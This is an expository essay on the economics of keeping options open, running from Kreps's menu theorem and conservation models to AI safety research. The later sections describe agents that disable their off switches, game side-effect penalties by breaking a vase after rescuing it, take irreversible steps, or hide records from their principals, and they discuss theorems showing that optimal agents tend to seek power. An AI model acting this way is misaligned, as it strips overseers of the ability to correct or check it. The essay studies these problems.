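Kreps (1979) formalized this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In his model, a person chooses a menu now and picks one item from it later. Suppose she has to book a restaurant months ahead. If she already knows that she will want fish that night, a menu of fish and steak is worth no more to her than a menu of fish alone. If she strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to either dish alone, her preference reveals that she is unsure which she will want.

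Kreps assumes that she can rank all menus consistently, and adds two axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding an item to a menu brings no gain, adding it to a larger version of that menu brings no gain either.

For example, if chicken adds nothing to a menu of fish and steak, it also adds nothing to a menu of fish, steak and lamb. Kreps proved that anyone who satisfies both axioms chooses as if she had a list $S$ of possible future tastes and valued each menu $x$ at

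$$V(x)=\sum_{s\in S}\ \max_{b\in x}\,U(b,s)$$

Here $U(b,s)$ is the value of item $b$ to someone with taste $s$. For each taste, she finds the value of the best item on the menu, and then she adds up these values.

Suppose a diner values fish at 10 and steak at 4 under one taste, and fish at 2 and steak at 8 under the other. Summed across the two tastes, a menu with only fish or only steak scores 12, and a menu with both scores 10 + 8 = 18. The extra 6 is the counterpart of quasi-option value, because she gains it by choosing after she knows her taste.

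Several different lists of tastes can fit the same choices, which makes it hard to say what the person expects to want. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who faces three dishes and always prefers a longer menu. Either of these lists explains her choices:

| Dish | List 1: value under each of three tastes | List 2: value under each of three tastes |
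|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With either list, any two dishes score 5 and all three score 6, while a single dish scores 4 or 3. But every taste in List 1 includes a tie, and no taste in List 2 does.

Dekel and colleagues tell such lists apart by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers dish A or a coin toss between B and C, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between A and B. Under List 1 the menu scores 5 with or without the addition. Under List 2 the addition raises the score from 4.5 to 5, because someone with the middle taste would choose it. So whether she values the addition shows which list describes her. They proved that the list is unique if her later choices maximise expected utility, and that such a list exists under mild conditions, mainly that she doesn't care whether she may also toss coins between the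 items on a menu.

This helps someone who can't foresee everything that might happen. The trustee with the old wood doesn't need to predict every event in the children's lives, only the ways they might rank what she can leave them. Nehring (1999) also treats a preference for flexibility as a response to contingencies that people can't list in advance. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether a person with a full list of possible tastes has failed to foresee anything. Their theorem also describes only the list of tastes a person already acts on, which may be too short. If it has never occurred to the trustee that a child might want the wood for its fungi, she won't give up anything to keep that possibility open.

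### Money for someone who does not know what to buy

A person's menu of choices tomorrow depends on what she owns today and what it costs to exchange it. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) defines the flexibility of an asset position by which positions its holder can reach at each switching cost. Graham-Tomasi later used a similar definition for both forests and factories.

Suppose a trader pays 2 whenever she buys or sells. If she holds money, she can get wool or timber for 2. If she holds wool, she can get money for 2, but timber costs her 4. Money is therefore the more flexible position. (The comparison has to leave out staying put, which is free for everyone.)

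Now suppose she will need either wool or timber, with equal probability. If she buys wool today, she spends 2 now and has an even chance of spending 4 more, so she expects to spend 4. If she holds money until she knows which she needs, she spends only 2. She should hold money unless wool would earn her more than 2 in the meantime. Holding money would save her only 0.4 if she were 90 per cent sure of needing wool, and nothing if she had to choose before learning anything. Jones and Ostroy likewise tie the value of flexibility to the amount of information a person expects to receive.

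Uncertainty about what they will want to buy may explain why people hold money even when other assets pay more. The economist Jacob Marschak argued in the 1940s that a liquid asset is valuable because its owner can move into something else after learning more. In the 1970s John Hicks made a similar point, that the owner of an illiquid asset has locked himself in. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to people who decide each period how much to spend and save while their tastes keep changing.

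If the trustee keeps the wood, she can still fell it later and have the money, less some growth. So the greater flexibility of money over timber or trees is not enough reason to sell. Ignoring the option of keeping what one has is harmless for the trader, who can always buy her wool back, but it omits the wood from the trustee's options. In Kreps's terms, she is choosing between a menu of the wood and a smaller fund, and a menu of only a larger fund.

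### Saving a resource for people who may value it more

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, asked how fast to use up a resource when later generations may want it more or less than we do. Their planner has a fixed stock of something like oil. Consuming an amount $c$ brings a benefit $u(c)$ and permanently reduces the stock. The planner discounts future benefits at a rate $\delta$. At some unknown date, tastes change once and for all. With probability $q$, the benefit of any given consumption is multiplied by $1+\alpha$, and otherwise by $1-\beta$. The average multiplier is

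$$\Gamma=q(1+\alpha)+(1-q)(1-\beta)$$

They proved that when $\Gamma$ is 1, the planner should consume exactly as if tastes would never change. She has a reason to save more of the resource only if she expects later generations to care more about it on average, not merely because they might.

This differs from the results about wild land because the planner in this model cannot make use of the news. If all future benefits double or halve together, the best way to use up the remaining oil stays the same, so news about tastes changes no later decision and has no quasi-option value. The planner needs to consider only how much the oil will be worth on average.

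If the planner does expect the resource to become more valuable, the effect is the same as a lower discount rate. Rearranging their equation for the best path of consumption gives an adjusted rate of

$$\delta-h\left(\frac{E[W']}{u'}-1\right)$$

where $h$ is the yearly probability that tastes change, given that they haven't yet. $E[W']$ is the expected value of one more unit of the resource just after a change, and $u'$ is the value of consuming one more unit today. The adjusted rate is below $\delta$ whenever an extra unit would be worth more after the change than it is now. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) similarly finds that uncertainty about future preferences can, under certain conditions, justify a lower discount rate.

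In general, the adjusted rate varies over time. If $h$ is constant and the benefit of consumption is logarithmic, the rate is constant and equals $\delta(\delta+h)/(\delta+\Gamma h)$. The table uses 2 per cent a year for both $\delta$ and $h$.

| Average multiplier $\Gamma$ | Adjusted discount rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% |

In this case the planner also uses up that percentage of the remaining stock each year. Even if she expects the resource to become three times as valuable, she only halves the rate.

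Beltratti and colleagues also studied a resource that people value for its own sake, such as a forest. People may come to value standing forest more or less, while the benefit of consuming it stays the same. Suppose a hectare yields timber worth 100 whenever someone fells it, and the next generation is equally likely to value the standing hectare at 150 or 50. Felling it now brings 100, and leaving it standing for ever is also worth 100 on average. But if the planner leaves it standing for now, the next generation can keep it if they value it at 150 and fell it if they value it at 50, which is worth 125 on average.

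In this second model, uncertainty is a reason to conserve even though tastes stay the same on average, because successors can act on what they learn about tastes. Beltratti and colleagues conjecture that the steady value of consumption encourages conservation here, though they say they can't formally prove it. Their equations imply that a planner facing this uncertainty should keep a larger permanent stock than one who knows that tastes won't change. Their closing claim that uncertainty alone gives no reason to conserve therefore fits an exhaustible resource such as oil much better than a renewable one such as a forest.

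### General capacity or particular things?

In a lecture from the early 1990s, *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, Robert Solow argued instead that we owe later generations a general capacity to live well, not any particular resource. We don't know what they will want, so it makes sense to leave them something they can put to many uses. If we use up one mineral, we can leave them machines, knowledge and other materials that do the same job.

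This is close to the case for holding money, and both assume that one thing can replace another. Beltratti and colleagues doubt that other goods could compensate later generations for the loss of something like Amazonia. Solow himself accepted, in another lecture of the period, that it makes sense to preserve some unique places for their own sake.

Substitution is a matter of degree. Suppose the children's well-being depends on the size of the fund, $m$, and of the wood, $e$, and equals

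$$\frac{1}{1/m+1/e}$$

If both start at 100, their well-being is 50. If the trustee sells part of the wood and leaves 80, the fund has to reach 133 to make up for it. If she leaves 60, the fund has to reach 300. If she leaves 50 or less, no fund is large enough.

In this example, accumulation also raises the value of the wood it was meant to replace. When the fund and the wood are both 100, the children would give up about 1 unit of the fund for 1 more unit of the wood. When the fund has grown to 300, they would give up about 9. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, argue along these lines that the greater wealth of future generations may strengthen the case for preserving environmental amenities. The common argument that our descendants will be rich enough to look after themselves is a good reason not to save more money for them, but a poor reason to clear a forest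 they couldn't buy back.

Solow's advice therefore seems right for most of what one generation leaves the next, since most minerals and machines have substitutes. For the old wood, the trustee has to judge how likely the children are to want it and how well money could make up for its loss if they did.

### Tastes that depend on what was left

An oil firm can treat the world price as given, because drilling one more well will barely change it. The trustee can't treat the children's tastes as given. If she keeps the wood, they may grow up playing in it and come to love it, but if she sells it, they may never miss it.

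Suppose a larger fund is worth 100 to a child who doesn't care about woods and 40 to one who does. Keeping the wood is worth 30 to the first child and 90 to the second. If each child has a 60 per cent chance of caring about woods whatever the trustee does, keeping the wood is slightly better, at 66 against 64. Now suppose the chance is 80 per cent for children who grow up beside the wood and 10 per cent for those who don't. Selling is then much better, at 94 against 78, mainly because most children who grow up without the wood prefer the larger fund.

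Cunha-E-Sá and Costa-Duarte (2000), in *Endogenous Future Preferences and Conservation*, similarly let the change in tastes depend on the state of the environment at the time, and found that the best policies become less conservative. In the trustee's case, the result could go the other way. If children who love the wood valued it at 130 instead of 90, keeping it would be worth 110 and would be the better choice.

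The harder problem is that the trustee no longer has one set of wishes to serve. Children who grow up beside the wood would prefer keeping it to selling it by 78 to 52, while children who grow up without it would prefer selling it by 94 to 36. So either policy is right by the tastes of the children who grow up under it. She was supposed to serve the children's final values, but those also depend on what she does, because her choice affects what they learn and reflect on. Waiting doesn't solve this, because their tastes form while she waits.

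### No common unit

When prices are uncertain, an investor can average a gain of 60 with a loss of 40 because both are in the same currency. There is no such common unit for comparing gains and losses under different tastes. Suppose the trustee can sell the wood now, or wait until she learns the children's tastes and accept a smaller fund if they want money. In the second row, she measures the value of money to money-lovers in units a tenth as large.

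| Scale for money-lovers | Sell now | Wait, then choose | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 | wait |
| Ten times larger | 4 + 60 = 64 | 10 + 50 = 60 | sell |

In each sum, the left-hand number is the value to children who love the wood, and the right-hand number is the value to children who want money. The money-lovers would make the same choices in the second row as in the first, since they still prefer 6 to 5 by the same proportion. But the change of scale reverses the trustee's decision.

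If waiting involved no loss, it would be better on any scale, since the money-lovers would get the full 6 and the wood-lovers would get 10 instead of 4. The trustee could then keep the option open without comparing the two groups. She needs a common unit only when one group has to give something up for an option that the other might want, which is almost always the case when the alternative is a fund that grows.

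Kreps's formula already has this problem, because a score of 10 could mean an even chance of a taste that counts for 20 or a 10 per cent chance of one that counts for 100. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that existing models of menu choice can't separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters. He separates the two by letting the choice of menu depend on outside information. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) also separates beliefs from tastes, and Ahn and Sarver do so by combining a person's choice of menu with what she later picks from it.

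These methods work for someone choosing for her own future, because her choices show how she weighs one possible self against another. The trustee's choices would only show how she weighs the children. She could learn how the children weigh their own possible tastes only by asking them before they have formed any.

Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, replaced the separate benefits of consumption and forest in the earlier work with a combined one. Welfare depends on $C P^{\phi}$, where $C$ is consumption, $P$ is the quality of the environment and $\phi$ is how much people care about it. With this change, expecting future generations to care more about the environment is no longer enough to justify caution. Whether caution is justified also depends on how impatient people are, how fast nature recovers, its initial state, and when tastes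 will change. If the planner knows that date and it is far off, she should hardly change course until it is near.

Suppose that nature recovers at 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is also 2 per cent, and the parameter for willingness to shift consumption over time is 0.5. The planner knows that $\phi$ will rise from 1 to 2 at a certain date, so her successors will care more about the environment than she does. By their formulas, she should consume more cautiously beforehand only if environmental quality, $P$, will be below about 1.27 on that date. If it will be higher, she should consume more freely. But the unit of quality is arbitrary, so the same forest could be rated 1 or 100. If the welfare formula stays the same when the unit changes, the successors' welfare counts for more or less relative to the present generation's, which can reverse the planner's decision.

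A chooser who doesn't want to pick a unit could admit that she can't rank some options. Kraus and Sagi find that someone who can only partly rank her future decisions, and who wants her choices to be consistent over time, will value flexibility. That supports keeping options open when values conflict, but it doesn't provide an exchange rate between the wood and the fund.

### When a larger menu is worse

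Under Kreps's first axiom, adding an item to a menu never makes it worse. That is reasonable for a firm without rivals, which can ignore an option it doesn't want, but people sometimes can't ignore one. Dekel and colleagues mention three reasons to prefer a smaller menu: commitment can help in dealing with others, an extra item can be a temptation, and a long menu can be hard to think through. They drop the axiom and show that their method still identifies when a person wants flexibility and when she would rather commit.

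Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled temptation by giving each item two scores, $u$ for how good the person thinks it is and $v$ for how tempting it is. They value a menu at

$$\max_{b\in x}\,[u(b)+v(b)]-\max_{b\in x}\,v(b)$$

Suppose one of the children inherits money at eighteen. A degree has a $u$ of 5 and a $v$ of 0, and a sports car has a $u$ of 0 and a $v$ of 3. If the trust pays only for a degree, the inheritance is worth 5. If she can spend it on either, she still chooses the degree, but having to resist the car reduces the inheritance's value by 3, to 2. If the car had a $v$ of 6, she would give in and the inheritance would be worth nothing.

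Relatives may also demand money from an untouched fund, and a trustee could refuse them more easily if the deed forbade her to sell. A child who has to compare two hundred possible uses for the money may spend months deciding or put off the choice for years.

Restricting the menu can also hurt the child, because the trustee doesn't know which tastes are temptations. Suppose the child may have a good reason to want a car, such as a job far from any railway. The unrestricted inheritance is worth 10 to her if she does and 2 if she doesn't, while the restricted one is worth 5 either way. The trustee should allow the car if the chance of a good reason is above 37.5 per cent. To estimate that chance, the trustee has to judge how well the child will choose as well as what the child will want.

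## How have AI researchers tried to make agents keep options open?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to judge how well a person will choose, as a trustee does when leaving a choice to a child. The robot works for a woman but is unsure what she wants. It is considering an action that would be worth $U$ to her, where $U$ may be negative. It can disable its off switch and act, which gives her $U$, turn itself off, which gives her nothing, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or turn it off.

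If the woman always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth $E[\max\{U,0\}]$ to her. If the robot decides by itself, the most it can achieve for her is $\max\{E[U],0\}$, which is never higher and usually lower. The quasi-option value of the wild land came from the same comparison, except that the new information here is the woman's decision.

Suppose the action will either gain her 10 or lose her 10. The table shows her expected gain or loss, depending on how confident the robot is that the action is good and how often she makes the wrong decision.

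| Robot's confidence | Robot acts at once | Robot waits, she never errs | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Waiting is better here only if she errs less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is 70 per cent confident should wait if she errs less than 30 per cent of the time, and one that is 95 per cent confident if she errs less than 5 per cent. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and expects to do worse if she ever errs. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

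They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better for her. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, $\pi'$ would be zero, so waiting could not help.

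Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found, however, that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They assumed that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the woman's decision. If it could learn about $U$ in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the model as a game in which nature first picks the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) let the person and the AI see different things. The AI may then disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a robot may have run a test showing that an action is worth 10, while the person hasn't seen the result and would stop the action because she thinks it's harmful. If the robot can't show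 her the result, it serves her better by acting. In this model, an AI always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less informed one. Yet giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less likely to defer.

### Penalties for lost possibilities

An off switch helps only if someone presses it in time, so researchers have also tried to build caution into the agent's objective. They mostly worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score its designers define. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to subtract points for breaking a vase on the way.

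The designer could penalise every action that the agent can't undo. But some tasks require irreversible steps, and a plain penalty for irreversibility is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measured how much an agent's actions put out of reach:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\}$$

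In this formula, $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 (it can never get there) to 1 (it is already there). The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states $S$, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

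Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, and the agent has to push a box out of its way. If pushing the box sideways rules out one arrangement and pushing it into a corner rules out six, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6, ignoring how many steps it would take to reach each arrangement. A plain penalty for irreversibility would be 1 in both cases, so the agent would take whichever route was shorter.

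Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means pushing the box into the corner, agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. Agents with the plain penalty or no penalty scored 0.

The choice of baseline caused more trouble. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents that compared the world with its starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. In another gridworld, the designers rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase before it fell off a belt. Some agents that compared the world with what would have happened without them rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt so that it broke.

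To prevent both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that step alone, and also projected its later effects. They acknowledged that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Inaction can itself be a large commitment, as it is when people keep burning coal while waiting for better climate science.

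### Rewards for possible future tasks

A broken vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from this reason and rewarded agents for leaving the world in a state where they could still do other tasks. At the end of the current task, an agent in state $s$ receives a bonus of

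$$\beta\sum_i F(i)\,E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be task $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the task would take from $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The weight $\beta$ is as high as it can be without stopping the agent from finishing its current task. Kreps's diner judged a menu similarly, by adding up its value under each taste she might turn out to have.

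This bonus also gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi, because a future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced an imaginary second agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. Under the default policy, the customer eats the sushi, so the real agent gets no credit for saving it.

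The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run. In the coin gridworld, the agent has to collect two coins and can jam two boxes against the walls on the way.

| Extra reward | Interfering with sushi | Jamming a single box | Jamming boxes while collecting coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
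| For future tasks, with a default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method was hard to scale up even slightly. With three coins and three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an approximation still left an average of 1.04 boxes jammed per run, down from 3.

Krakovna and colleagues also found a fault with comparing each action to doing nothing at that step. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. They recommend running the default policy from the start of the task instead. However, that kind of comparison led some of the earlier agents to put the rescued vase back on its belt. They leave open how to choose the default.

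*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robot planning by estimating how much effort future tasks will take. In one example, a robot has to move a white block that is in the way. A short-sighted planner puts it on the blue region, where it blocks the next task, while the anticipatory planner does slightly more work to put it on the white region straight away.

### Keeping the ability to pursue other goals

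Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise changes in what the agent could achieve if it had a different goal. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward it could expect under auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Doing nothing is the action $\varnothing$. The agent's reward for its main goal, $R$, becomes

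$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the agent could earn 10 under each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing. If an action lowers one of these amounts to 4, the fraction is 6/20. With the weight $\lambda$ at 0.67, the usual value in the experiments, the agent's reward falls by 0.2. It falls by the same amount if the action instead raises one of them from 10 to 16.

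Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. The attainable utility agent behaved as intended in all five, an agent with a relative reachability penalty in three, and an agent with no penalty in two. The comparison partly reflects the choice of baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue some of them often stays able to pursue others. This may help the trustee whose list of possible tastes is too short. If she keeps the old wood for a child who might want to climb trees, she also keeps it for one who turns out to care about its fungi. But a wood is much more complicated than a gridworld, and a few random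 goals may miss most of what matters in it.

One version of the method failed to protect the off switch. It compared how well the agent could pursue an auxiliary goal if it disabled the switch now and if it first did nothing for one step. Since the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, the two options looked almost the same. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary goal that pays 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it a step later is worth 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, rather than the difference of 250 between disabling the switch and being shut down. The successful agents used a model of the world to look several steps ahead.

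The weight $\lambda$ is also difficult to choose. If it is above 1 in these gridworlds, the agent never finishes its task, because finishing ends the run and so rules out every auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent operates, with statistical guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the $Q$ values with any score the designer chooses.

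### Why keeping options open can mean avoiding shutdown

The penalties assume that an agent needs encouragement to keep its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that for most goals, in certain environments, an agent that maximises its reward will keep options open anyway. They define the power an agent has in state $s$ as the reward it could achieve on average over many possible goals:

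$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from $s$ if its goal is $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$ because the agent can't change it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose one of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. It gains the extra 1/6 because it chooses after learning the goal. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

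A small example shows why most goals favour keeping options open. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can go left and be shut down, or go right and settle in either of two other states. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these, so going right is better in the other four. With a hundred final states, shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of the assignments.

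Turner and colleagues prove more general results in a similar way, by swapping rewards between states. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger side or make no difference. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its scoring. Staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, while dying leads to a single final screen, so most reward functions favour staying alive. An agent that considered only the next step would not have this tendency.

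These theorems do not estimate how likely designers are to choose a particular reward function, because they count every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards and that trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to nearly optimal behaviour, but it still describes incentives and does not measure what trained systems do.

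### Whose options?

The same theory implies that an agent will usually avoid both breaking a vase and being switched off, since either would reduce what it can do later. The people it acts for would welcome its care with the vase, but probably not its avoidance of being switched off. A firm deciding when to build a factory doesn't face this problem, because it makes the choice itself and keeps the profit.

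Suppose an estate has three possible uses, and the trustee and the children each assign every use an independent random value between 0 and 1. If the children can instruct the trustee, they will choose the use they value most, which on average is worth 0.75 to them and 0.5 to her. If she changes the deed so that they can't instruct her, she can expect 0.75 and they can expect 0.5. The estate still has three possible uses, so counting them would not reveal the change.

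The off-switch experiments show the same conflict. With some baselines, agents penalised only for losing abilities disabled their off switches, because staying on did not reduce their abilities. Turner and colleagues therefore penalised gains as well as losses, arguing that the designers must remain able to correct the agent. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains can also hinder changes that people want.

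Even a penalty on gains protects the principals only indirectly, because it measures what the agent can do. Suppose an agent locks the estate's documents in a safe and only the agent knows the combination. It can still read the documents, as it could before, so its penalty may be close to zero, but the children can no longer check what it does.

A more direct approach is to measure the principals' control. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that maximised a person's control over the future behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it behaved like adversaries. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that an agent could destroy one possibility and create another without changing a measure of total control. To protect the children's options, someone still has to decide which ones matter and whose they are.

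### Do language-model agents stop before it is too late?

Language-model agents carry out written instructions using software tools, such as programs that send emails or book flights. Their instructions rarely include a penalty for every harmful side effect, so the agents need to recognise when to stop or ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task, but refuse the other or ask for clarification.

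Each task has two versions that differ in one detail. For example, an agent has to prepare a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but in one version the official register lists 2025 as the approved year. In other tasks, one version has a missing detail, a broken tool or a risk that appears only after the agent has started. An agent passes only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing can't score above 25 per cent.

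The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues also report that a model's skill at tasks was a poor predictor of whether it stopped when it should. Some agents took an irreversible step and only then said that they shouldn't proceed. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then found no suitable seat, which left the traveller with no flight. They could have looked for a seat first without giving anything up.

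The overall score doesn't measure how often agents make irreversible mistakes, because about half the tasks ask only for information and don't involve changing the environment. Each model also attempted each task only once. Liu and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2026, so later models may do better. They mention two other tests from about the same time, one of when agents should stop and one of a checkpoint agents pass through before acting.

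A checkpoint can help if it tests for ways an action could be wrong. Oh and Ok (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm it. In their method, before an agent changes anything, it predicts the result, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests for them with steps that change nothing. It acts only if it can rule out every problem on the list.

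This raised the success rate on difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model used its extended reasoning mode, and by 25.2 points when it didn't. Oh and Ok conclude that the agents already had some ability to notice their mistakes but rarely used it. But their tests measured task success, so they don't show how many of the avoided mistakes would have been irreversible.

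### Commitments that close off a better bargain

An agent can also give up options by making a binding commitment. Suppose two AI systems are dividing a resource, and each can bind its successor to demand 60 per cent. If neither can see the other's commitment in time, they may lock in demands that total 120 per cent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, plans to test whether language models make or recommend such commitments too hastily.

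It mainly concerns commitments that rule out "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two sides could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept its outcome instead of fighting a real one. They would make the same demands as before but avoid the destruction.

The planned tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents, and finally to more realistic simulations. The researchers would look for models that endorse a rigid commitment, fail to suggest a clearly better arrangement, or make a high-stakes decision without gathering information when they have the time and tools to gather it. They would also test whether the models understand the concepts and know which questions experts still dispute. The group has published its plans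 but no results. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how far findings about today's models will apply to future ones.

Training models to avoid commitments could also do harm, because some useful arrangements may work only if an agent adopts them early. One example is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of the agent's original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments.

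If developers try to keep humans in control by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval, the rule could also prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone. But the AI would then have to judge when the exception applied, so its principals would give up some control over its goals in exchange for protection against threats.

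## Does the theory support accumulating first and deciding later?

A trustee who doesn't know what the children will want can sell the old wood, let the fund grow and leave them to decide how to use the money. AI safety researchers discuss a similar plan on a much larger scale. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a world that people share with unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers never wanted. Such an AI has definite goals, whereas people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano suggests that they may not need to know yet, because an aligned AI, one that tries to do what its users want, could gather influence on their behalf and let them decide later how to use it.

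### Keeping pace with a rival

Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The word "stealing" comes from game theory, where it describes one player adopting whatever strategy would have worked for the other. The aligned AI would find equally good strategies by searching in the same way as the unaligned one, without having to watch it and copy its moves. In the simplest case, it would make money the same way its rival does but put it in a different bank account.

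Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest, divided into 99 groups with 1 per cent each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each can expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people can expect to keep 99 per cent between them even if they don't yet know their final values.

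Taylor's argument applies to games in which the players divide a fixed total. Christiano gives an example where it fails. In his example, 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy that strategy because it has far more to lose.

Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build clever AI systems without learning to align them, in which case they can't use AI to gain flexible influence.

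Christiano gives the benefits of growth little weight in the case for accumulating quickly. He thinks that what people can eventually achieve depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources, but astronomical events take millions of millennia, and our decisions change the date of settlement only by decades. If the resources within reach shrank by a billionth every year, for example, a 50-year delay would lose one part in 20 million of them. He concludes that present decisions, unless they cause extinction, affect the long run mostly by changing how much weight different preferences carry.

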